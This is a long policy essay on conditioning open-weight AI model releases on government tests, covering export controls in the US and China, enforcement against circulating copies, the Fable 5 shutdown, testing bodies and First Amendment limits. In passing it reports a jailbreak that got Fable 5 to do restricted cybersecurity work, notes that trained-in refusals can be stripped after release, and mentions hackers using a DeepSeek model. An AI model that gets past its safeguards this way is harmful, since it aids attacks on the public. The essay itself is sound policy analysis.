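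The same questions apply to hacking and biology. Tse and colleagues include society's resilience, meaning how well people can withstand and recover from harm, among the four things they weigh when setting thresholds. But honest answers will lead to different rules in each field. For hacking, a delay of a few months makes sense if software companies and their customers use it to repair what the model can attack, and it should end once they have. For biology, a few months is rarely enough to build a defense. If a model gives substantial help with a pandemic weapon, officials would need to withhold its weights for as long as the restriction keeps that help out of reach, and offer researchers access some other way.

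Some computer systems resemble biology in that defenders can't fix weaknesses quickly. Firefox can update itself overnight, but a water utility may run control equipment that nobody has updated in 10 years and that it can't switch off for repairs. Delaying a model's release by a few months would help protect Firefox a lot but would barely help the utility. A threshold for cyber capabilities based on how quickly the best software companies issue patches would leave the utility exposed.

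## Whether a restriction could hold against foreign and already published models

Holding back a model for six months helps a hospital only if attackers can't get an equally good one elsewhere. Whether a government can prevent that depends on where the developer is and whether the weights are already public. Meta, an American company, controlled the weights of Muse Spark Open until October 15, and Moonshot AI, based in Beijing, controlled those of Kimi K3 until July 27. Nobody now knows how many copies of either model exist or who has them.

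### An American model before release

A restriction would be easiest to enforce against an American developer, because its offices, bank accounts and executives are in the United States. Until it publishes a model, it can also usually account for every copy of the weights. If the law required Meta to withhold a model that had failed a government test, a court could fine the company or order its managers to comply. An employee could still leak the weights, or a foreign intelligence service could steal them, but most people would have to wait until another developer published a comparable model.

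Order 14409 gives officials no such power. The nearest substitute is export control law, under which the Commerce Department can require a license before anyone sends sensitive technology abroad. On June 12, the department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person, even one living in the United States, access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to an article in the legal publication Lawfare, the U.S. government had previously applied export controls to AI chips but never to a model.

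The directive took effect at once because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if applied at "the right chokepoints," because a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights. Before release, governments can apply the controls to the developer.

Export law also has a large exception for published information, including software that is already widely available to the public, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. Sanctions law has a similar exception for "informational materials," and the essay traces both to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information.

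The Commerce Department's January 2025 rule on model weights kept this exception, excluding any model whose weights had been "published." The rule required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, roughly twice the computing used for the most advanced models of the time, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*. The department rescinded the rule in May 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

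The exclusion for published weights would have made the rule useless as a release condition. If Commerce had refused a developer permission to send its weights to a customer in Brazil, the rule's wording would apparently have let the developer post them on a public website, after which nobody would have needed a license to send them anywhere. The rule also covered weights that foreign developers trained on US-controlled hardware, unless they published them. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* noted that this gave countries that wanted to escape Washington's control a reason to favor open models. A rule meant to keep dangerous weights private would have to restrict publication itself, which raises harder free-speech questions.

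Even a rule that binds every American developer leaves foreign ones free to publish. Within days of the June directive, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a license that lets almost anyone use it, and advertised access without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen at about the same time. The directive didn't cause either release, since both must have been in preparation before it, but it gave Z.ai a strong selling point.

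### Kimi K3 and Washington's options

The Chinese company Moonshot opened its model K3 to users of its own service on July 16. Within a day, K3 had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard, a first for a Chinese model, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* reported that K3 ranked fourth in the world on a broader index. Moonshot published the weights 11 days later, and until then only the company and the Chinese government could have kept them private.

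In the week before the weights came out, the Trump administration accused Moonshot of distilling American models. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reports that Moonshot denied the accusation and that several AI researchers questioned whether it was technically plausible. Officials reportedly considered adding Moonshot to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. They also reportedly considered an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table," Lawfare reported.

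Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* on July 24 that some Chinese companies looked certain to be added to the Entity List. But by early December, there appears to have been no public announcement that Moonshot had been listed or sanctioned, or that American companies hosting its models had been made liable.

Officials justified these measures by citing how Moonshot had allegedly built K3, rather than what testers found it could do. A bill Representative Bill Huizenga proposed in April also focuses on how models are built. It would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models and to consider sanctioning them, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. If a developer trained an equally dangerous model without copying anyone, the bill would give officials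 no reason to act.

Adding companies to the Entity List might not have achieved much anyway, because a listing mainly restricts what Americans may export to a company. GZERO Media wrote that it would effectively cut off American access to the listed companies' models, but Z.ai's experience suggests otherwise. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee on China say that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is already on the list. The company still published GLM-5.3, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reported in October that customers could get its products through Amazon's cloud service.

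MacCarthy proposes a stronger incentive. He would require every model, foreign or domestic, to comply with American safety rules before its developer could offer it in the United States. Moonshot could still publish a model that failed, but it would lose American hosts and customers. That loss would matter little to a company that earned nothing from American downloads, but the House committees report that new Chinese licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The more Chinese developers earn from these agreements, the more they would lose by ignoring a failed test, though a company whose government wanted the model published would probably publish it anyway.

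The US government can act earlier by restricting access to chips. Lau and colleagues report that on November 16 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centers. A week later, the department added seven Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, which faces allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China.

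But chip controls can't respond to a test of a finished model, because the chips have already been used to train it. They slow the development of harmless models along with dangerous ones, and they may also encourage open releases. GZERO Media attributes China's openness partly to the chip shortage, since a company with limited hardware benefits when developers around the world improve its model.

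Officials could deny future chips to any company that publishes a model after it fails the government's tests, but that threat would have little effect on a company that isn't receiving chips anyway. As of May, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for Alibaba, which publishes many open-weight models. None had been shipped, and Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of its H200 chip to China.

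### What China requires before release

The Chinese government can stop a Chinese developer from releasing a model much more easily than Washington can. In early July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models. The strictest option was to bar public release, according to CNAS. Days later, President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to encourage open source, but also called for monitoring and emergency response systems. By August, Cheung and Wang expected officials to let companies publish basic models freely, review frontier models for security, and keep the most sensitive ones inside China (*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

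On October 16 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. A company would need a license to export the weights or other core technology of a model that was trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top 10 on measures such as performance or usage. ChinaTalk found that no Chinese model had reached the training threshold and that four, including K3, had passed the parameter threshold.

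For a model above these thresholds, the proposed treatment depends on how foreigners would get it:

| How foreign users get the model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through the Chinese company's app, website or online service | No export license |
| On overseas servers owned by the Chinese company | Possibly an automatic license |
| On a foreign customer's servers | License |
| By downloading newly published weights | Automatic license |
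| By downloading weights that are already public | Not covered |

An automatic license may be only a formality. In *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, Colville reports that a ministry spokesperson suggested companies could report an export and go ahead immediately. For imports of goods, however, automatic licenses usually take 10 working days. Colville expects officials mainly to monitor open releases, but notes that they could later use the same procedure to delay or block one.

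The draft is stricter about hacking. It would ban the export of AI technology that can generate malicious code and evade defenses well enough to attack critical infrastructure, military or core government systems. This comes close to the release condition that Amodei and MacCarthy want, because it would depend on what the technology can do. It is unclear whether the ban would cover a general-purpose model that was not built for hacking but is good at it. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the range of technologies covered as unsettled.

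These controls were still a proposal in early December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). Because the draft exempts weights that are already public, ChinaTalk thinks developers have a reason to release large models before it becomes final. But one requirement, that companies register exports of the listed technologies, took effect immediately. On October 22 an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Officials learn from registration what is leaving the country, but there is no sign that either company had to pass a safety test.

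### Whether Chinese developers are becoming less open

In October, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS wrote in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* that the draft signaled a potential shift away from China's longtime support for open weights. In November, Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive hacking ability of their newest models, Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. But DeepSeek published DeepInfer, software that helps AI models run more efficiently, four days after the government announced the draft.

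If these companies really made their models worse at hacking, the proposal has already achieved some of what an American release condition is meant to achieve. But if the models were only trained to refuse, users could remove the refusals after release. If the models did lose hacking ability, nobody appears to have published tests of whether attackers can restore it.

Some dangerous models would remain available even if China kept its most capable models closed, because smaller Chinese models would still be free to download and a company in another country could publish a large one. But a closed Chinese frontier would weaken the argument that American restrictions accomplish nothing because China will publish equivalent models. In October, a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson said one reason for the controls was the risk that non-state groups would use AI to attack critical infrastructure,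 which is much the same risk that worries Washington. Many supporters of open weights assume instead that Beijing wants its most capable models to spread.

The two governments could act on this shared concern. MacCarthy wrote in August that they were due to begin talks on AI safety in September, and he wants them to use the talks to restrict dangerous models. He points out that American and Chinese police already cooperate against child pornography networks and cyber scam centers. Neither government appears to have announced that open weights are on the agenda.

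An agreement about open weights would be unusually easy to check. Each country could promise not to let its developers publish a model that completes a certain set of simulated attacks. If China approved a model that broke the agreement, American testers could download it and find out within days. It would be too late to recall that model, but they could refuse to trust the next approval. The agreement would not prevent China from secretly training a powerful model for its army, which Amodei thinks may be the worst danger, because nobody would publish that model.

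### When copies are already in circulation

MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argues that a US ban on published weights would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers from using them, while bad actors abroad would still download them. Amodei gave a similar reason for opposing a ban on Chinese models.

MacCarthy replies that attackers also depend on companies the law can reach. They have to download the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on servers from companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft. He compares a ban to laws on guns and copyright, which governments enforce even though some people break them. He concedes that foreign companies and data centers are a gap, and would rely on international cooperation to close it.

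He is right about most users. If Hugging Face removed K3 and the big cloud companies refused to run it, a startup's lawyers would tell it to choose another model. But the ban is meant to stop attackers, and an attacker needs only one copy. Copyright law still helps a film studio if one viewer in 10 watches a pirated copy, because the other nine pay. If one criminal gang in 10 got K3, the ban would have failed to stop that gang, which could then pass copies to the rest.

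Running the model is harder than finding it. K3 needs about 18 large AI chips, so most gangs would have to rent them. The Manhattan Institute notes that some hosts, such as Together AI and Fireworks, run open-weight models themselves and sell access. These hosts know which model each customer is using and could stop offering a model the same day it was banned.

Other companies rent out chips and let customers install whatever they like. To enforce a ban, these companies would need to inspect customers' files or at least verify who the customers are. A bank that rents chips to keep its data private would object strongly to inspections. Controls on rented chips would not affect smaller models that people run on their own computers. The Atlantic Council reports that new laptops with up to 128 gigabytes of memory can run models of roughly 120 billion parameters.

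Identifying a banned model is also difficult. A host can calculate a file's cryptographic hash, a short code derived from its contents, and compare it with the hashes of banned files. DoorDash told the House committees that it validates model files this way. But changing even one of K3's 2.8 trillion weights gives the file a completely different hash. To detect altered copies, a host would need to look for similar patterns in the weights, and heavy modification could hide those too.

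Modified copies can multiply quickly. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen models on Hugging Face, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026). If testers found a dangerous ability in an original model after thousands of people had adapted it, officials would have to decide whether to ban every derivative or test them one by one. Many would be harmless, such as a version shrunk to sort customer emails.

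Recent attacks suggest that an American ban could do little abroad. The House committees cite public reports that an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October with a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. In October the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson. DeepSeek also sells access online, so the hackers may not have needed the weights. But if they ran their own copies outside the United States, no order to Amazon or Hugging Face would have stopped them.

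If a test finds a serious danger the day after a model is published, removing the weights from the main download sites will keep some people from getting them, although anyone who already has a copy can post it elsewhere. If the test finds the danger a year later, removal would mostly inconvenience legitimate users. The test result would still help defenders, who could learn which kinds of flaws the model exploits and repair those first.

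### Government purchasing and the House report

The government can always decide what it buys. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* cites analysts who suggested in July that procurement rules and published security findings would be more workable than an outright ban, which could be hard to reconcile with the First Amendment. The House committees took a similar approach in their November 20 report.

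The committees found that American companies already depend heavily on Chinese models. In August, 60 percent of the tokens Americans used on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), a column about the report. The committees warned that such figures could drastically understate the total, because OpenRouter doesn't see what companies run on their own servers. They also found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones.

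The committees examined three companies in detail. Airbnb used Alibaba's models in customer support, Cursor had built its main coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and DoorDash had approved several families of Chinese models. According to Yeni Şafak, the investigation did not establish that any of this had led to a cyberattack or data leak.

Uren found the committees "a bit handwavy" about the security risks. The committees warned that ordinary evaluations might miss dangerous behavior in Chinese models, but he thinks that is true of any AI system. The companies were already taking precautions. DoorDash, for instance, told the committees that it treats all model output as untrusted. Uren thinks the bigger danger is economic, because Chinese models may be good and cheap enough to beat American ones.

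The committees compared Chinese models with Huawei equipment, which American carriers kept buying after Congress warned about it in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment. The committees would ban Chinese models from federal systems, bar federal contractors from using them on government work, and stop agencies from spending federal cybersecurity grants on them. They also recommended an AI bill of materials, a list of the models and components inside a product.

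That list would be useful whatever Congress decides about Chinese models. If testers discovered that a popular open-weight model could be made to leak passwords, an agency with good records could identify every affected product in an afternoon. Without those records, it might spend months asking its suppliers.

The proposed ban, however, would depend on where a model comes from rather than how it performs in tests. It would forbid a harmless Chinese translation model but allow an American model that tests had found dangerously good at hacking. The ban also addresses the risk of depending on a model more than the risk of being attacked with it. A federal agency that stopped using K3 would avoid any hidden flaws in the model, but it would be just as exposed to a hacker who had downloaded K3 to break into its network.

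## Who would decide, and what free-speech law allows

Someone could agree that tests can identify dangerous models and that holding a few of them back would prevent attacks, but still not want the government to have the power to block releases. An official with that power might use it against a company that criticized the president, or threaten to use it to win a concession on something else. A perfectly accurate test would not prevent this if the official could ignore the score. There is some evidence for this worry, since in June 2026 officials restricted two companies' closed models and gave the public little explanation.

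### The condition of CAISI

CAISI is the obvious agency to run mandatory tests because it already evaluates both closed and open-weight models. In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. In its worst-case study of gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least $1 million to spend on computing. If CAISI spent $1 million on each model, studying 10 models would use its whole annual budget and leave nothing for salaries.

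The center also lacks stable leadership. Its director lasted only days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now also the center's acting director. In August, members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems.

Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics fear that the administration could alter or tone down findings to please the tech industry. An administration could also exaggerate a finding about a company it disliked.

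Others think that working more closely with Trump's staff could bring the center prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point about prominence, since CAISI's own department restricted Anthropic's models in June without publishing any finding from CAISI. A tester with the president's attention might have had more say. No extra money had arrived by November. Congress could provide it without the informal reporting, and could also require the center to publish its results. It could give the director a fixed term too, though that might not offer much protection, since the Supreme Court has increasingly let presidents fire the heads of agencies that Congress meant to be independent.

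In October Trump put four officials in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, including Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026). Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that Clayton's and Michael's roles show the administration treating model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy. Because so many officials are involved and no law gives any of them the decision, a developer who objected to a request to delay a release might not know whom to persuade.

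### The Fable 5 shutdown

Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model for general use, on June 9. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued an export-control order that led the company to switch off Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 for everyone. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's employees, from using the models, and reportedly gave the company as little as 90 minutes to comply.

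The order cited a broad concern about emerging technologies essential to national security, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defense think tank RUSI. The specific dispute was over a jailbreak. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* explains that Amazon researchers had reportedly made Fable 5 do cybersecurity work that its safeguards were supposed to prevent. The government disclosed no specific threat. Anthropic replied that other available models could already do the same work and that defenders did it routinely. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter.

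This was an argument about marginal risk. Officials never had to answer it in public, though they may have had a good answer. A senior White House official told Politico anonymously that the government had turned to export controls only after "begging" Anthropic "for hours" to cooperate. The remark suggests officials were reacting to the company's behavior as well as to the danger of its model.

The dispute ended in a private agreement. The blogger thezvi reports in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that more than 100 American institutions got Mythos back around the end of June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1. In the letter lifting the controls, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, while Mythos 5 would go only to approved American organizations. The Commerce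 Department explains many of its export restrictions in the Federal Register, but the Atlantic Council notes that in this case it left no clear guidance for the next company.

Anthropic was already in a dispute with another part of the government, the Pentagon, which in March had labeled it a supply-chain risk, a designation usually reserved for foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, arguing that the label was retaliation for its refusal to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Judge Rita Lin found that the company would probably succeed on that claim and granted a preliminary injunction, according to the news outlet SAN (2026). EFF, a digital-rights group that supported Anthropic in the case, calls the administration's approach to AI safety "haphazard at best." No public evidence shows that the June order was also retaliation, but without detailed reasons,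 outsiders had no good way to tell whether it was justified or vindictive.

### Approval of GPT-5.6's customers

Later in June, OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at first, with the government approving each customer. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office had requested this. Lutnick personally pressed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to get approval from other agencies before even this limited launch. Altman told his staff that he did not want to work this way in the long term, SAN reported.

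OpenAI had released the model, called Sol, by mid-July. Before the release, the company made significant changes at the government's request, according to Eastland and Cook in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*. Neither the changes nor the government's criteria for approving customers appear to be public. OpenAI and Anthropic complained that the interventions were excessive for the safety problems officials had identified.

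Both companies complied even though Order 14409, signed the same month, disclaimed any power to license models. According to the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Michael has since said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate." The institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that this or a future administration could use the same powers on a company whose models it considers "too woke." RUSI adds that without a common standard, each company has to bargain with the government alone, and that a company recently designated a supply-chain risk has little leverage to refuse.

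Opponents of a release condition can cite what officials did in June as a reason not to give them more power. Supporters can answer that officials did it without a release condition, and that a statute would set public criteria that companies could hold them to. Without a formal power, officials may continue to rely on informal ones. The supporters' answer is persuasive only if the statute also stops officials from going around it. If the Commerce Department could still use export law to order a developer to withhold a model that had passed its test, the developer would have to satisfy two regulators and would have little certainty from either.

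### Secret tests and how to contest them

A tester may need to keep its results secret as well as its questions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, whose authors include a former chief AI officer of the NSA, warns that a body testing every frontier model would produce findings with national-security value and become a prime target for spies. If CAISI learned that a model could disable a particular brand of water pump, publishing the details would endanger every town that uses the pump.

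The case for classifying the threshold, as the American order does, is much weaker. If a rule barred the release of any model that takes over a simulated company network without human help in more than half its attempts, an attacker who read the rule would learn almost nothing useful. The Atlantic Council wants the criteria for restricting a model to be public even if some technical details of the tests stay classified. RUSI points to the European Union's AI Act, which lets officials demand documents and evaluate models under published legal provisions.

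A developer whose model fails a classified test needs a way to check whether the result was wrong. The evaluators might have counted a lucky guess as a successful attack, or the model might have found the solution online. The developer could find this out from the record of what the model did, but that record might also reveal the classified questions.

Courts have dealt with a similar problem in foreign investment. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the government had to show the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but could withhold the classified evidence. By analogy, an AI developer might get a description of the test, its model's score and the threshold, but not the questions.

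That may not be enough to find a mistake. A second evaluator with security clearances could repeat the test, or the developer could send a lawyer and an engineer with clearances to inspect the full record. A judge could also examine the secret material in private, but a judge who hears only the government's explanation may struggle to spot a flaw in a hacking exercise. These arrangements favor big American companies, which can hire people with clearances. A volunteer project probably has nobody who would be allowed to see the material, and a Chinese developer certainly wouldn't. Publicly funding an independent evaluator to repeat the test would help volunteers more than a right of appeal they can't use.

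The Atlantic Council proposes that in an emergency, officials make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before they suspend public access to a deployed model. Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the suspension would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. This would have forced the government to explain itself in June. But the standard wouldn't work for unreleased open weights, because a model nobody outside the company has used cannot yet have caused ongoing harm. Officials would have to base their finding on expected harm, which is easier to assert and harder for a developer to disprove.

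### Who should run the tests

An Atlantic Council proposal would separate testing from enforcement. CAISI would review models, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau could restrict one only after a written finding from CAISI, and CISA would supply information about threats. An official who wanted to punish a company would need help from scientists in another office. The proposal's author acknowledges that companies may stop sharing information voluntarily if that information can lead to a restriction. Mandatory access would fix that but require a larger CAISI.

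Private evaluators could do some of the work. Under the White House accord signed in September, the companies promised to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and an independent committee is to meet by January 31, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). These auditors check whether a company's internal controls and detection systems work, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A tester would instead decide whether a model is safe to publish. Even if an auditor correctly found that a company's monitoring works well, that monitoring would not cover weights the company later published.

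The Associated Press pointed out that AI companies can also limit an outside evaluator's access or stop using it. The Council on Foreign Relations compares evaluators paid by AI companies to credit-rating agencies, which before the 2008 financial crisis rated securities for the firms that issued them. Accreditation would help if the government set standards for evaluators, could withdraw approval from a careless one, and chose which evaluator tested each model. Developers would pay into a common fund, so an evaluator would not lose income by failing a model. The government could then buy expertise it lacks and still make the final decision.

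In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for a third kind of body, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organization that supervises American brokerage firms. The firms pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, oversees it. The AI regulator would also have reported to the SEC, and AI companies and Wall Street firms would have helped set its safety standards. Eastland and Cook reported that the body's funding, the tests it would require and the SEC's role were unclear.

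FINRA tries to limit its industry's influence by requiring more public board members than industry ones. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that even public members can drift toward industry's priorities. It wants the writing of standards funded entirely from outside the industry, with companies paying only for shared testing tools. Industry influence is a particular concern for open weights because most of the companies able to fund such a body sell closed models, and they would be setting the standards for free competitors to their products. European and Asian governments would probably also hesitate to accept verdicts from a body funded by American companies.

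The comparison with FINRA also fails because a brokerage must belong to FINRA to deal with the public, so FINRA can enforce its rules by expelling a firm. An open-source project can publish without joining anything. To give an AI body the same power, Congress would have to forbid nonmembers from publishing capable models, which is the restriction the voluntary body was supposed to avoid. Courts would probably also require government review of the body's decisions. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the expulsion, because letting a private body make the final decision was probably unconstitutional.

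The Trump administration circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory AI body, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that legal liability was the best safeguard. He also warned against letting large AI companies capture their regulators and called for more American open-source models, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*.

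David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objects that any such regulator would be a "DMV for AI," like the state offices where Americans wait in line for driver's licenses. He says it would create long queues and handicap the country against China. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Kahn (2026) replies that restaurants and carmakers thrive under safety rules and that China regulates AI more strictly in some respects. The restaurant comparison does little to answer the worry about queues, since a restaurant can usually keep serving while it waits for its next inspection, but an AI developer could not release its model until the test was over. Sacks's objection is therefore a good argument for a firm deadline and enough staff to meet it.

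A government agency has a better claim than a private body to make a binding decision, because it can hold classified information, it answers to Congress, and developers can sue it. Accredited evaluators could do much of the technical work. None of this would restrain an agency whose leaders wanted to abuse their power, so courts would need to be able to overrule the agency quickly.

### Prior restraint and the encryption cases

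Even if Congress makes release depend on tests, courts may limit that condition, because the First Amendment protects publication as well as speech. A government order that forbids publication is called a prior restraint. American judges are more suspicious of prior restraints than of penalties after publication, since material that has been published can at least be seen by the public, including whatever the government objected to.

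In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not justified stopping them. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country. But in 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no appeals court ruled on the order.

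A court that applied Stewart's standard to open weights would rarely allow a restriction. The standard requires that harm will "surely" result, while the argument from irreversibility can justify a delay when the chance of a catastrophe is only 1 percent. Whether the government could restrict a release therefore depends heavily on whether weights count as speech.

The closest precedents come from encryption. In the early 1990s the government classified strong encryption as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle online, and officials told him he would have to register as an arms dealer and get a license. He sued, and a federal judge ruled that his code was speech. In November 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to a less restrictive list, but the new rules still required a license to publish encryption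 code online.

In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled that these restrictions were also unconstitutional. The judges objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline for deciding on applications, and that applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. Their opinion covered source code, which programmers write and read, and left open whether the same protection applies to code that only machines read.

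The full court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case. Regulators loosened the rules again before the rehearing, and the case later ended on a technicality. Bernstein had largely won what he wanted, but the case produced no final appellate ruling that others could rely on. People who cite *Bernstein v. United States* as proof that the government cannot license code are relying on a trial judge's decision and a withdrawn appellate opinion.

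Other appeals courts have since treated source code as speech without giving it full protection. In 2001 a court in New York upheld an order forbidding a website to post a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The judges accepted that the program was speech but applied a more lenient test because the order was aimed at what the program did. That case resembles a ban on posting weights more closely than the Pentagon Papers case does.

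### Whether weights are speech

No court has had to decide whether the First Amendment covers model weights. A company that lost access to Anthropic's models sued over the June directive, but it disputed only the scope of the export-control law.

An essay in Lawfare argues that language models, because of how they are made, are models of expressive activity and so have a claim to be treated as "pure speech." If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a restriction no broader than necessary. The essay acknowledges that this is contestable and does not claim that AI is beyond regulation.

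In *AI + 1A*, a paper from the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) defends free-speech protection for what models write. He argues that Americans have a right to receive information from any source, and that a company makes expressive choices when it selects training data and shapes a model's guardrails. He compares these choices to the editorial decisions the Supreme Court protected in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media. If he is right, a ban on publishing weights would interfere with both the company's choices and the public's access to the results. The Abundance Institute had already told NTIA in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that the First Amendment limits government power over the publication and use of open models.

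Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, disagrees because programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. A file of weights can contain 2.8 trillion numbers, and people don't read it to learn its developer's views. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a law restricting dangerous weights targets what they do, not what they express, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such laws even for source code.

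The law professor Salib thinks that what models write isn't speech in the full sense, because no protected speaker is communicating through it. But regulating tools that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers, also burdens speech, and courts give those tools weaker protection. On this view, the government would still need a good justification for a release condition, but it wouldn't have to show the near-certainty of harm that Stewart wanted.

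I think courts are unlikely to fully protect model weights as speech, and that the case for doing so is the weaker one, because a developer does not choose, and often cannot predict, what its model will write for users. A court could still easily find some expression in weights. The strongest objection to Rozenshtein is that a digital film is also a file of numbers that only a machine can read, and films are undoubtedly speech, but a film's director has chosen what viewers will see.

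The kind of danger being tested may also matter. Blocking a model because it can break into networks by itself looks like regulating a tool, while blocking one because it explains how to make a pathogen looks more like censorship, since the government is objecting to information that a person would read. The government's interest is stronger in the biological case, but the argument that it is regulating content is also stronger there.

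### What courts have required of licensing schemes

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless. This is sensible because the protections would make it harder for officials to act arbitrarily whatever courts decide, and would give the law a better chance of surviving if courts decide that weights are speech.

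Courts worked out the main protections in cases about film censorship. In the early 1960s Maryland required theaters to submit each film to a board before showing it. Ronald Freedman showed one without submitting it, and the state convicted him even though it conceded that the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction in 1965. It held that a censor may block a film only for a short, fixed period before a court reviews the decision, and that the court must then rule promptly. The censor must also start the court case and prove that the film is unprotected.

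The Court has since relaxed these requirements for permits that do not depend on what someone wants to say. In 2002 it let Chicago require permits for large events in its parks without the deadlines and court procedures it had demanded of Maryland. Officials still needed clear standards that a court could enforce. A release condition for weights might get the same lenient treatment, especially for hacking, but lawmakers would be unwise to count on it.

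The June interventions would fail even the Chicago test, because no public standard set out what either company had to do. Bills introduced since then come closer to passing. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would let a developer publish if the NSA missed its deadline, and Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge before halting a model.

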